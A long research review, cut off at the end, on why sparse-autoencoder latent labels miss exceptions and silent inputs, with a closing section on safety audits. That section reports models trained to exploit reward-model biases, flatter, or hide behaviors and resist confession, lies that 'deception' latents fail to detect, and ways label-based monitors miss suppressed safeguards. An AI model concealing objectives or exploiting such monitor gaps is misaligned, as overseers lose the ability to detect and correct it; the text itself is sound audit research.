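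The labels had an average F1 of 0.56, although OpenAI's method had scored all of them at least 0.8. Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between the two scores was −0.1. A strong correlation is less likely in a range as narrow as 0.8 to 1, but within that range a higher score from OpenAI's method didn't indicate a more accurate label.

Some of the errors look like missing exceptions, though a single sentence can't establish one. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one labeled "color-related words" fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". In the first case, "Thursday" was the first word of its sentence and "Wednesday" came near the end of another, so the neuron may have depended on the preceding words rather than the day.

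Vague wording makes some exceptions impossible to score. Huang and colleagues ask whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. If it does, a neuron that doesn't activate on question marks shows that the label is wrong, but otherwise it supports the label. More than 30 percent of the labels in OpenAI's dataset contain the similarly vague phrase "related to".

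A latent's usefulness for a known task can also show that its label is wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on language model activations for 113 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they also found the SAE latent that did best by itself and had GPT-4o label it. One latent identified things connected with Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Perhaps many of its examples were Italian names in lists of authors. Kantamneni and colleagues don't give a label score for this latent, so the case doesn't show whether a score would have caught the error.

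Another latent had a real gap that an ordinary test would have missed. It almost perfectly separated English sentences that contained "living room" from those that didn't, and its label referred to living rooms and parlors. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all, and its AUC fell to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The label would look accurate on English text, however many examples were tested.

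The best latent for deciding whether a historical figure was male had a label that began "references to female individuals". Its AUC was 0.892, presumably because the classifier gave it a negative weight, so a figure was more likely to be classified as male when the latent was inactive. Kantamneni and colleagues list this label among those that fit their task, and it may well be correct.

This latent is an ordinary presence feature, and its inactivity is informative only because every prompt names a person. On general text, it could also be inactive because the text is a recipe. Its use in the classifier doesn't show that it encodes the absence of men either, since adding a man to a text about a woman needn't lower its activation. A latent's inactivity can therefore be useful in one dataset without the latent needing a "not" in its label.

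### Testing the latent without a label

Several methods test the latent directly, without a label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), the evaluator gets four texts that activate a latent and one "intruder" that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. If people or models can do this reliably, the latent has a recognizable pattern, even if the pattern is hard to describe.

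People picked the intruder 65 percent of the time on 56 latents from a small language model, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. They were right 78 percent of the time when the texts came from the strongest tenth of a latent's activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results closely matched theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The models' accuracy correlated with the latents' fuzzing scores (0.74) and detection scores (0.59).

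The intruders are texts that activate some other latent, so they are rarely near misses. For the city latent, an evaluator could easily spot a recipe among four texts about Chicago, Houston, Denver and Boston. If the intruder were a text about New York, the evaluator would have little reason to choose it. The latent would then score badly and might look uninterpretable, even though its rule is simple.

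Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that takes less compute. It uses numerical representations from a small model to measure whether activating texts resemble one another more than they resemble random texts. The method often performed close to chance, partly because the representations contain little information about which token activated the latent. It would also be unlikely to reveal an exception, because a text about New York resembles one about Chicago whether or not the latent activates on both.

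A more direct test changes one property at a time. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) created pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute, to test whether image SAE latents respond to the change as human annotations predict. The equivalent for text is replacing "Chicago" with "New York" in a sentence. They found that larger dictionaries can respond less consistently, although one might expect more latents to separate concepts more cleanly.

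Tian and colleagues come closest to measuring sensitivity, which is what a missing exception affects. They have a language model imitate texts that activate a latent, then count how many of the imitations also activate it. They prompt the model to preserve what the examples have in common and vary only what differs between them.

To check the imitations, judges rated how closely 102 texts were related to the examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of these, 62 were imitations that had failed to activate the latent, 24 were real activating texts, and 16 were imitations written for other latents. The judges rated only one of the 62 failed imitations "unrelated". They rated all 16 texts written for other latents as unrelated or weakly related.

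The main results concern an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less, and eight fired on none of their imitations. For three of the eight, the cause may have been that the imitations began with the word that should have activated the latent, with no context before it.

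These latents had survived a strict selection. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 latents and kept 2,061, using two requirements:

- The latent had to provide at least 15 activating texts in a sample of 2 million tokens, which excludes rare latents.
- At least 90 percent of those texts had to activate it after being cut to ten tokens on either side of the activating token.

In a separate comparison of SAEs this size, the second requirement removed 79 percent of the latents it applied to. It rules out failures caused only by shortening the text, but it also excludes many latents that depend on distant context, such as the invented one that needs a fictional doctor. The proportion of insensitive latents among the 1,347 therefore can't be generalized to the whole SAE.

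A high sensitivity doesn't rule out an exception. If B makes up 5 percent of a category and the ten imitations are a random sample of it, the chance that none is a case of B is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. If none is, the measured sensitivity is 1. The imitations may also be less varied than a random sample, because the model bases them on examples that never include the exception. Given texts about Chicago, Houston and Denver, it might write only about similar cities.

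A low sensitivity doesn't establish an exception either. The latent might track something narrower than the judges noticed, or it might activate only with more context than the imitations provide. Absorption is another possible cause, and it would create consistent gaps. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, which is consistent with absorption, since that also tends to increase with dictionary size. But sensitivity also fell with size in Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, so absorption may be only part of the explanation.

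The texts that fail to activate a latent are more informative than their number. If a latent fires on five imitations out of ten and the other five all mention New York, an exception is likely. If it fires on some sentences about New York but not others, the cause must be something else. Testing ten sentences about each of the 20 largest cities would make the difference much clearer. The city latent would fire on every sentence except those about New York and Los Angeles, for an overall sensitivity of 90 percent. A latent that missed one sentence in ten for every city would have the same overall sensitivity but no exception to add to its label.

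## Which methods examine the inputs on which a feature is silent?

The city latent's exception is hard to find because New York has to be singled out from all the other texts on which the latent is silent. A researcher who thinks to test "New York" can find it with a few sentences. To find such exceptions, researchers can search a corpus for texts that resemble the activating ones but leave the latent silent, have a language model write new ones, or change a single detail of an activating text. They can also look inside the network for whatever keeps the latent off.

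### Near misses from a corpus

Delphi, EleutherAI's software for labeling latents, can search for near-miss negatives automatically. As Atkinson and Feucht describe, it uses an embedding model to convert each snippet into a list of numbers, with similar lists for snippets about similar things. Delphi then picks the silent snippets whose lists are closest to those of the activating ones. Its "contrastive explainer" receives activating and silent snippets in the same prompt. The search adds little computation, since the embedding model can be small and Delphi can store its output for later runs.

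Suppose one silent snippet in 1,000 mentions New York or Los Angeles. A pool of 100,000 then contains about 100 such snippets. If the search ranks even a few of these near the top, the explainer receives a counterexample, whereas a random sample of 50 would contain none 95 percent of the time.

The ranking depends on the embedding model, though. Atkinson and Feucht's example uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that often did little better than chance when Paulo and Belrose used it to separate activating snippets from silent ones. It seems to capture a snippet's general topic better than the token on which the latent fires. For a snippet about a trial in Chicago, the nearest silent snippets might be about trials in Toronto. For the latent that fires on words starting with S, the search would be nearly useless, because "short" is unrelated in meaning to "Saturday" or "sofa".

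*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also searched for sentences that resemble those activating a latent but leave it silent, because existing labels tended to be too broad. Testing labels on these sentences exposed biases in existing labeling methods. Dividing each label into components and revising it through a branching series of alternatives produced better labels.

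Random negatives are still common. *DECODE* (2026) uses three explainers to label each latent and gives each label three scores, but it draws its silent texts at random. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses near misses, but only the scorer receives them. The explainer receives only activating texts, so a near miss can lower a label's score without helping to correct the label.

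### Counterexamples written by a language model

A search can only return texts in the corpus, but a language model can write new texts that should activate the latent if its label is right, and revise the label when they don't. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4 do something similar in 2023.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) trains the explainer itself, using activations as feedback. Neuronpedia had labeled one latent as instructions for web development, but texts written from that label didn't activate it at all. The trained explainer's label named the programming language Dart and specific objects in its code, and texts written from this label activated the latent strongly. Another latent had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The explainer only has to be trained once, which makes this approach attractive for large dictionaries.

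In both cases the correction was a narrower category. No such category fits the city latent, because no ordinary phrase covers Chicago, Houston and Denver but leaves out New York and Los Angeles. Its label needs an explicit exception, and a trained explainer would still need evidence of which cities to exclude.

### Agents that test and revise labels

Agents can gather evidence about silent inputs by running experiments on a latent, as MAIA does for image models. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5 ten top-activating examples of a latent and had it write four hypotheses. Unlike most labeling prompts, the prompt instructs the model to consider what might *not* activate the latent and to include at least one negative control. For each hypothesis, the system writes a test text, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis.

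Some of the resulting labels contain exclusions. One latent in Qwen3-4B fires on the common noun "amnesty" but not on "Amnesty International". Neuronpedia's label for a latent in Gemma-2-2B described locks and similar constructs in multithreaded programs. SAGE tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door" and added to the label that ordinary uses of "lock" don't activate the latent.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 120 latents from three models. They had a language model write sentences from each label and measured what fraction activated the latent at more than half its maximum strength. The average was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. The correlation between predicted and actual activations differed less, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method.

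Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent called DAFI that tests a label's boundary directly. A language model writes prompts that fit the label and similar prompts that fall just outside it. *Coverage* is the share of fitting prompts that activate the latent, *rejection* is the share of outside prompts that don't, and the score is their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{rejection}}{\text{coverage} + \text{rejection}}.$$

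On 100 latents, DAFI scored 91.4 percent and SAGE 78.3 percent. Both used nearly 0.8 million tokens per latent. DAFI's labels had scored 82.1 percent before revision, so the revisions added about nine points.

A label that omits an exception can still pass this test. If the label is "U.S. cities", the outside prompts might mention Toronto or the state of Texas, and the city latent is silent on all of them. If two of ten fitting prompts mention New York or Los Angeles, coverage is 80 percent, just enough to pass, and the score is 89 percent. A third such prompt would make the label fail. But DAFI's guidelines recommend narrowing the label to the observed pattern when coverage is low, and they suggest explicit exclusions only when rejection is low. The agent could still work out the exception from the prompts that failed, but the score doesn't identify it.

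In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) tested each hypothesis on 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 matched texts that shouldn't. They used seven metrics to rank a one-shot label against up to four revisions. A revision came first for 64 percent of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But with four revisions, one of them would come first 80 percent of the time even if all five labels were equally good. Individual cases are more convincing. For example, one label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, and the revisions added that the text was informal French.

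Agents in *Multi-shot AutoInterp* predicted activations 7.7 percent more accurately than existing methods on latents that are hard to interpret. But Parkhamchuk and Payne found no improvement with an agent that could write negative examples, matched pairs and texts meant to disprove its own hypothesis. The agent's labels averaged 80.9 percent on detection across 27 latents, compared with 85.1 percent for Delphi's one-shot labels. Labels by human experts, who could test prompts and steer the model, averaged 58.0 percent.

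Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer is partly to blame because it handles qualified labels badly. For one latent, the label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 percent, while a human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59 percent. As they adjusted the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's, because Delphi's scored well. Their view that the human labels were better rests largely on their own criteria, and 27 latents is a small sample. If they are right, though, a correct label such as "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles" could score lower than "U.S. cities".

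Their agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, even with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. At that price, a million latents would cost between $390,000 and $1.7 million.

### Testing every case

An agent tests only the cases it comes up with, but some categories are small enough to test completely. One of DAFI's tools inserts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records the latent's activation. For the latent that fires on words starting with S, this would list every exception that is a single token, including "short".

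Liu and colleagues report that the templates require processing 0.59 million token positions for one latent, compared with 4.72 million for a pass over a corpus. The final labels were slightly worse, at 88.5 percent instead of 91.4 percent. The templates also provide almost no context, so alone they would miss a latent that fires on typos only in code. Names that span several tokens, as "New York" usually does, need a separate list.

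Arithmetic also allows complete testing. Ameisen and colleagues could measure each latent's activation on every addition problem in the range they studied. From ordinary text examples, they had thought that one latent detected sums ending in 5, but it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Checking that the latent is silent on a problem like 7 + 8, whose sum also ends in 5, rules out the first label.

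### Pairs of prompts

Replacing "Chicago" with "New York" in one sentence shows what stops the latent from activating, whereas two unrelated sentences differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Testing each pair also takes only two short runs of the model.

*CE-Bench* (2025) uses pairs of stories that describe the same subject in contrasting ways. It averages each latent's activation over each story, takes the absolute difference between the two averages, and uses the largest difference as a score for the SAE. No language model has to judge the result. But the two stories differ in many words, so the score doesn't show which words caused the difference, and an absolute difference doesn't show which story the latent was less active on.

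Even a one-word change can be ambiguous. "New York" and "Los Angeles" are both two-word names, so a latent that fires only on one-word city names would also fire on "Chicago" and be silent on both. Adding "San Diego" to the test would distinguish the two explanations. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* that this is a general risk. Latents that researchers select by contrasting reasoning with other text may respond to superficial cues that tend to accompany reasoning. To check for this, they insert these cue tokens into other texts and have a language model look for counterexamples.

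Whoever chooses the pairs must also know what to vary. They would have no reason to compare Chicago with New York unless they already suspected that New York was special.

### Inactive features in attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how latents excite and inhibit one another on a particular prompt, so it seems a natural place to look for suppression. Ameisen and colleagues explain why it is invisible there by default. The graph contains only active latents, and the edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the weight

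$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The pre-activation of $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges. On "New York", the invented city latent would have an edge of +4 from "U.S. city" and an edge of −6 from "New York or Los Angeles". But the latent is inactive, so the graph contains neither the latent nor its edges. A negative edge appears only if the latent it points to stays active in spite of it.

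Leaving out inactive latents keeps the graph manageable, since only about a hundred latents are active per token, out of as many as tens of millions. Leaving them out also means assuming that only active latents matter to the model's answer. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a counterexample, because explaining why the model invents an answer requires explaining why these features were off. Researchers can add an inactive latent to a graph if they already suspect it matters, but a main attraction of these graphs is that they can reveal mechanisms nobody suspected.

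Ameisen and colleagues want to find features that could have been active if something had been different. One method is to compare pairs of prompts and keep the features that are active in at least one prompt of each pair. This method revealed the "can't answer" features, and the researchers expect such pairs to be important in many future analyses.

They also suggest an approach that wouldn't require a guess about what to vary. Researchers could remove active latents and look for inactive ones that are "one ablation away" from firing. If $h_t$ is the pre-activation of an inactive latent and $\theta_t$ is the level above which it fires, the condition is roughly

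$$h_t \le \theta_t \quad \text{but} \quad h_t - A_{s \to t} > \theta_t \quad \text{for some active latent } s.$$

On "New York", the city latent's pre-activation is −3. Removing the −6 edge raises it to 3, and the latent fires. On the sourdough recipe, the pre-activation is −1 and there is no negative edge to remove, so the latent stays silent. This test distinguishes suppression from a lack of excitation.

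Ameisen and colleagues offer this only as a possibility. Removing one latent at a time from a prompt of 20 tokens with 100 active latents per token would take 2,000 runs, though each run would give new pre-activations for all the inactive latents at once. The list of candidates could also be long, with 3,000 entries if one in 10,000 of 30 million latents met the condition by chance.

The search could miss real suppression too. If two latents each contributed −6, removing either one would leave the city latent at −3, still inactive. This problem is realistic because a group of features for known people and known answers suppresses the "can't answer" features. Attribution graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they leave out suppression that works by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to.

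Studying the connections between latents directly, without a particular prompt, doesn't avoid the difficulty. Many of these connections are interference. A natural filter keeps only connections between latents that often fire together, but it also discards any connection through which one latent reliably silences another, because those two latents never fire together.

Later work has done more to spread the method than to solve this problem. In a review by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others describe public tools that people had used to make more than 7,000 attribution graphs. They still list how to identify important suppressive edges as an open question. The labeling agents of 2025 and 2026 instead examine silence by starting with a latent that someone has already chosen and writing texts for it. Minimization and non-target attribution search for inhibitors,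 but their detailed tests were on image models.

### A protocol for the city latent

A researcher could combine these methods to label the latent for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. The steps are hypothetical, and the activations come from the invented example.

The explainer drafts the label "U.S. cities" from activating snippets. In a second call, it lists names to test: the 20 largest U.S. cities, five small towns and five foreign cities for comparison. In a third, it writes ten sentences with a gap for the name, such as "After the conference we flew to ___." The context has to come before the gap, because later words can't affect the latent's activation on the name. A short program then puts each name into each sentence and runs the 300 texts through the model and its SAE.

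| Name | Sentences in which the latent fires | Average pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 10 of 10 | 3 |
| San Diego | 10 of 10 | 3 |
| New York | 0 of 10 | −3 |
| Los Angeles | 0 of 10 | −3 |
| Toronto | 0 of 10 | −1 |

The San Diego result rules out two-word names as the cause. New York and Los Angeles have lower pre-activations than Toronto, which suggests inhibition rather than a lack of excitation. But a pre-activation equal to Toronto's wouldn't rule out inhibition. If "New York" contributed −4 instead of −6, it would cancel the +4 from "U.S. city" and leave Toronto's −1. In that case, the researcher could remove the "New York" signal from the model's activations and check whether the latent's pre-activation rises to Chicago's level.

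The next step is to find which latents fire instead, by listing those active on "New York" in nearly every sentence but not on "Chicago" or "Houston". *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the latent for a given concept, has a tool suited to this. An agent submits up to 64 texts, and the tool returns the most active latents, or the activations of latents the agent names, with their ranks in the whole dictionary.

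Finding a New York latent doesn't settle much, since a large dictionary would probably have one anyway. The more informative question is whether the model's activations on "New York" still contain the direction that the city latent writes. Let $x$ be the activations on a name and $\bar{x}$ the average for foreign cities in the same sentences. The strength of that direction is

$$d = (x - \bar{x}) \cdot w^{dec}.$$

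If $d$ is about as high for New York as for Chicago, the model represents both as U.S. cities and only the SAE treats them differently, which is called absorption. In that case, the New York latent should write part of the city direction, and setting this latent to zero should make the model worse at questions such as which country New York is in. If $d$ is close to zero for New York, the model itself probably represents New York differently.

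| | Learned exception | Absorbed exception | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence on "New York" | In every sentence | In every sentence | In some sentences, and for other cities too |
| City direction in the model's activations | Weak or missing | About as strong as for Chicago | About as strong as for Chicago |
| Latent that supplies the city direction instead | None | The New York latent | None consistently |
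| Label | "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles" | The same, with a note that other latents cover the two cities | "U.S. cities", with a note on reliability |

In practice, $d$ will often fall somewhere in between, because directions overlap in superposition. A second SAE trained on the same activations would help, because a learned exception should reappear in it, whereas absorbed exceptions vary between SAEs. In a TopK SAE, a clearly positive pre-activation on a silent text suggests that the latent was excluded because other latents had higher pre-activations.

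Before rewriting the label, the explainer generates variants such as "NYC", "Brooklyn", "New York State" and "Hollywood" to check whether the exception covers a name or a place. The scorer then tests the old and new labels on 50 fresh texts, some of which mention the two cities.

### What a million latents would cost

The table counts calls to the explainer and scorer, assuming that the scorer judges five texts per call.

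| Step | Calls per latent |
|---|---|
| Draft the label | 1 |
| List the cases to test | 1 |
| Write the sentences | 1 |
| Suggest variants of the silent cases | 1 |
| Rewrite the label | 1 |
| Score both labels on 50 texts | 20 |
| Total | 25 |

The full protocol would take 25 million calls for a million latents, but most of its steps are unnecessary for a latent that fires on every case it should. If only a tenth of latents had a consistent gap, the average would fall to 5.2 calls per latent, or 5.2 million in total. At about 1,000 tokens per call, even the full protocol uses 25,000 tokens per latent, roughly a thirtieth of what DAFI uses. At the prices Paulo and colleagues gave for detection, scoring a million latents would cost about $5,900.

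The model under study would also have to process about 450 short texts per latent. At 15 tokens per text, that is about 7 billion tokens for a million latents. Sharing tests between latents would reduce this, because one run gives the activations of every latent in the dictionary. In the annotations that *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* examines, the 20 most common labels cover half of the annotated latents, so one set of tests for each of those labels would be enough to start checking that half.

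At this scale, chance would produce many false exceptions. Suppose a latent fires on a random half of the texts that fit its label. The chance that it is silent on all ten sentences about a given city is 1 in 1,024, so the chance of a false exception among 20 cities is about 2 percent. A million such latents would produce about 20,000 false exceptions. Retesting each one with ten new sentences would reduce this to about 20, if the misses are independent.

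Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* describes a more efficient method for a related problem, testing whether latents are causally necessary. It limits the share of false discoveries across a whole dictionary and lets researchers stop testing at any point. With some adaptation, it could use few texts for latents with obvious results and more for doubtful ones.

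The protocol's main weakness is the list of cases, since a language model is unlikely to list an exception like "short". Vocabulary scans and near-miss searches can add cases the model leaves out, but they require running more texts.

A latent that fires on nearly everything needs a different procedure, because "any text" has no useful list of subclasses. Its silent tokens are rare, so a pipeline could collect them and give them to the explainer as if they were activations. For the latent that is silent only inside quotation marks, every example would be a quotation, and the explainer would only have to describe what the examples have in common.

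## What can a safety audit miss by relying on labels?

A wrong label for the city latent does little harm, but safety auditors use the same kind of label to look for dishonesty, hidden goals and harmful requests. They may search a dictionary's labels for a word such as "deception" and examine the latents that match. They may run a suspicious transcript through the model and read the labels of the latents that fire. They may also choose a few latents to monitor and look more closely when one fires.

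A search turns up only latents whose labels mention the concept. A list of the latents that fire on a transcript leaves out the silent ones, and a monitor is only as good as the sensitivity of its latents. An auditor who relies on labels can therefore make three errors:

- taking the silence of a "deception" or "harmful requests" latent as a sign that nothing is wrong
- overlooking a safeguard that is normally on but that something has suppressed
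- trusting a broad label whose latent has an exception, and so missing every case of that exception

### What labels have added to audits

In Anthropic's 2025 hidden-objective audit, researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training. The model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper listing 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

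SAEs may not have been essential to the audit. Its lead author, Marks, later wrote in a forum discussion that semantic search, which finds training documents similar in meaning to a query, was a good baseline for the same task.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated such audits with three agents. One, an investigator, can chat with a model, analyze data and use interpretability tools. On the hidden-objective model, agents could succeed with an SAE whose training data included the documents about the Oxford paper, but they failed with an SAE trained without those documents.

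Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test with a newer agent and an SAE trained only on general data. The SAE did not reliably improve the agent's results, whatever other tools the agent had. The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for the idea of a reward-model bias. A missing latent explains this failure better than a bad label does, and better labeling can't fix a missing latent.

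Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to admit it. An agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each tool. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses at the behavior, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

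| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a general test of behavior | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs helped little on any type of model. On the versions easiest to audit, the five tools that use the model's internal activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but the strongest of them were not SAEs. On versions with stronger training against confessions, the same five tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 points.

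The SAE tool shows how an audit can leave out inactive latents. It ran 50 general prompts through the model and kept the 50 most active latents at each token. It then discarded latents whose labels described low-level or grammatical features, along with tokens whose labels had no common theme. The agent never received inactive latents, so it could not have noticed that one should have fired.

Anthropic's 2026 audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview used interpretability tools mostly to investigate particular incidents. These audits provide case studies rather than success rates, because nobody has a complete list of what the auditors should have found.

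### Lies that leave "deception" latents silent

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested "deception" latents on outright lies. They gave language models the transcript of an invented political game. In the game, the model was secretly the Fascist Leader, other players demanded to know its side, and a rule against lying was not enforced. All 38 models lied at least once.

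The researchers searched the labels of an SAE for Gemma 2 for words such as "deception" and "falsehood", and checked whether the matching latents fired during the lies. Latents labeled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not fire in most examples. Only one expected latent, which concerned secrecy, fired reliably.

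They also adjusted more than 100 latents in Llama 3.3 70B as it played a version of the game with snails and slugs. Neither turning "deception" latents down to the minimum nor turning them up stopped the model from falsely claiming to be a snail. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas when they applied it to a latent with that label. Suppressing three latents at once did occasionally prevent the lie, but it made the output much less coherent. Turning up a latent labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" could also make the model lie in response to prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

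A latent labeled "deception" could stay silent on a lie because its label is too broad. The label can describe text about deception, such as a novel about a betrayal, or text that deceives, such as a candidate's claim to be a Liberal, which may deceive without mentioning deception. If the latent fired reliably on the novel and never on the lie, the fault would lie in the label, not the latent. Running the latent on stories about betrayal and on plain lies would test this. If it fired on neither, the latent itself would be at fault.

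The SAE may also have no latent for the model's own lying, or the model may represent these lies as something else. The prompt instructed the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so it may have represented its speech as a move in a game. In that case, a latent for real-world deceit would probably not have activated.

The failed suppression is weaker evidence than it seems, because turning down a latent that is already inactive should change little. The study was also small, with 2 to 30 trials per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. It still shows that inactivity in these latents isn't evidence of honesty, because they mostly did not fire even when the lies were plain.

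In a second experiment, the researchers ignored labels and compared all of an SAE's activations on 149 prompts about insider trading. The activations separated cases where the model made the illegal trade from cases where it refused. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". These labels fit the format of a trade order, so the activations may distinguish trading from refusing without reflecting dishonesty.

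### Harmful requests and trained probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more controlled test of whether SAE latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B could detect prompts with harmful intent. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusal. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count, so a detector couldn't succeed just by finding dangerous words.

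One study compared latents with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activations by a weight learned from labeled examples and adds up the results. The detectors were trained on about 4,000 prompts. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not appear in training.

The probe's AUC was 1.0 on the training prompts and above 0.999 on the final test. The best single latent did much worse and couldn't separate the training prompts. A combination of about 20 latents separated them and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the final test. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the probe.

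A bad label can't explain this result, because Smith and colleagues chose the latents by their performance, not their labels. The latents may have had gaps, or the SAE may have lacked a necessary latent. There is some evidence that the SAE lost relevant information. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the final test than one trained on the activations themselves, though the two scored almost the same on prompts like those in training. The model may also not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case no small set of latents would capture it, however good the SAE. The researchers suspect a mixture of these causes.

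Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not beat a probe at this task. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't a question about SAEs. One of the researchers replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggests the SAE hadn't found the right concepts. Another commenter suggested that the model may represent harm slightly differently from how the datasets define it. An SAE that captured the model's representation would then lose to a probe trained on the datasets' definition, even though the SAE described the model more faithfully.

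Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAEs did not consistently improve on simpler classifiers across their 113 tasks. A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* argues that using one layer for every task is unfair, because a concept may take up only a few latents at another layer. The choice of layer could therefore change which method performs best on a given task.

An alarm attached to the SAE's best "harmful intent" latent would miss requests that a probe catches, whether the SAE is flawed or accurately represents a different concept. For safety monitoring, those misses matter more than most of the disputes about why they happen.

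Probes need labeled examples, so auditors can't train one to detect a problem nobody has thought of. Probes can also learn accidental patterns in those examples. In an early version of the DeepMind data, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so the latent's inactivity predicted a harmful prompt. A probe trained on this data could have learned to treat any prompt without a question mark as suspicious. The researchers noticed the problem by inspecting the latent and cleaned the data before training the probe, so part of the probe's success came from the SAE.

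### Safeguards that a label search overlooks

The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are active by default, and the model can invent an answer when something wrongly suppresses them. Suppose an auditor examines a transcript in which the model made up a paper by a well-known researcher. The list of active features might include ones for the researcher's name, machine learning and academic titles. The "can't answer" features, which should have stopped the model from answering, would be missing because they were inactive.

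A search of the labels for "hallucination" or "dishonesty" would probably miss a latent labeled "can't answer". An auditor who found it would have no reason to connect it with invented answers, because the label doesn't show that the latent is active by default.

The audits and benchmarks described above don't measure how often audits miss a suppressed safeguard, so the rate is unknown. One behavior in the benchmark of Sheshadri and colleagues is similar to a suppressed safeguard. The altered model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and behaves normally with everyone else. Its answers to these researchers differ from its other answers in that they lack criticism. None of the tools that use internal activations helped the agent discover this behavior.

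The SAE tool had two disadvantages here. Its 50 general prompts presumably did not come from people claiming to work at Anthropic, so they would not have triggered the behavior. Even with a suitable prompt, a latent for criticism would have been inactive and therefore missing from the tool's output. This explanation is after the fact, and the benchmark doesn't test it.

The agent did much better when it could have the model write the user's side of a conversation. Some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. It had to find the condition, a user who says they work at Anthropic, before it could notice that criticism was missing. The agent identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two versions of the model with weaker training against confessions.

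An auditor could make the same comparison with an SAE by submitting one flawed research proposal twice, changing only the author's employer, and listing the latents that fire in one case but not the other. If a latent for pointing out errors fired for only one employer, it would be on that list, whereas an auditor who looked only at the active latents in the other case would miss it. If an earlier version of the model is available, the auditor can also run the same prompts through both versions and look for latents that no longer fire. Neither comparison can show that a safeguard is missing if the model never had it.

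### An exception behind a broad label

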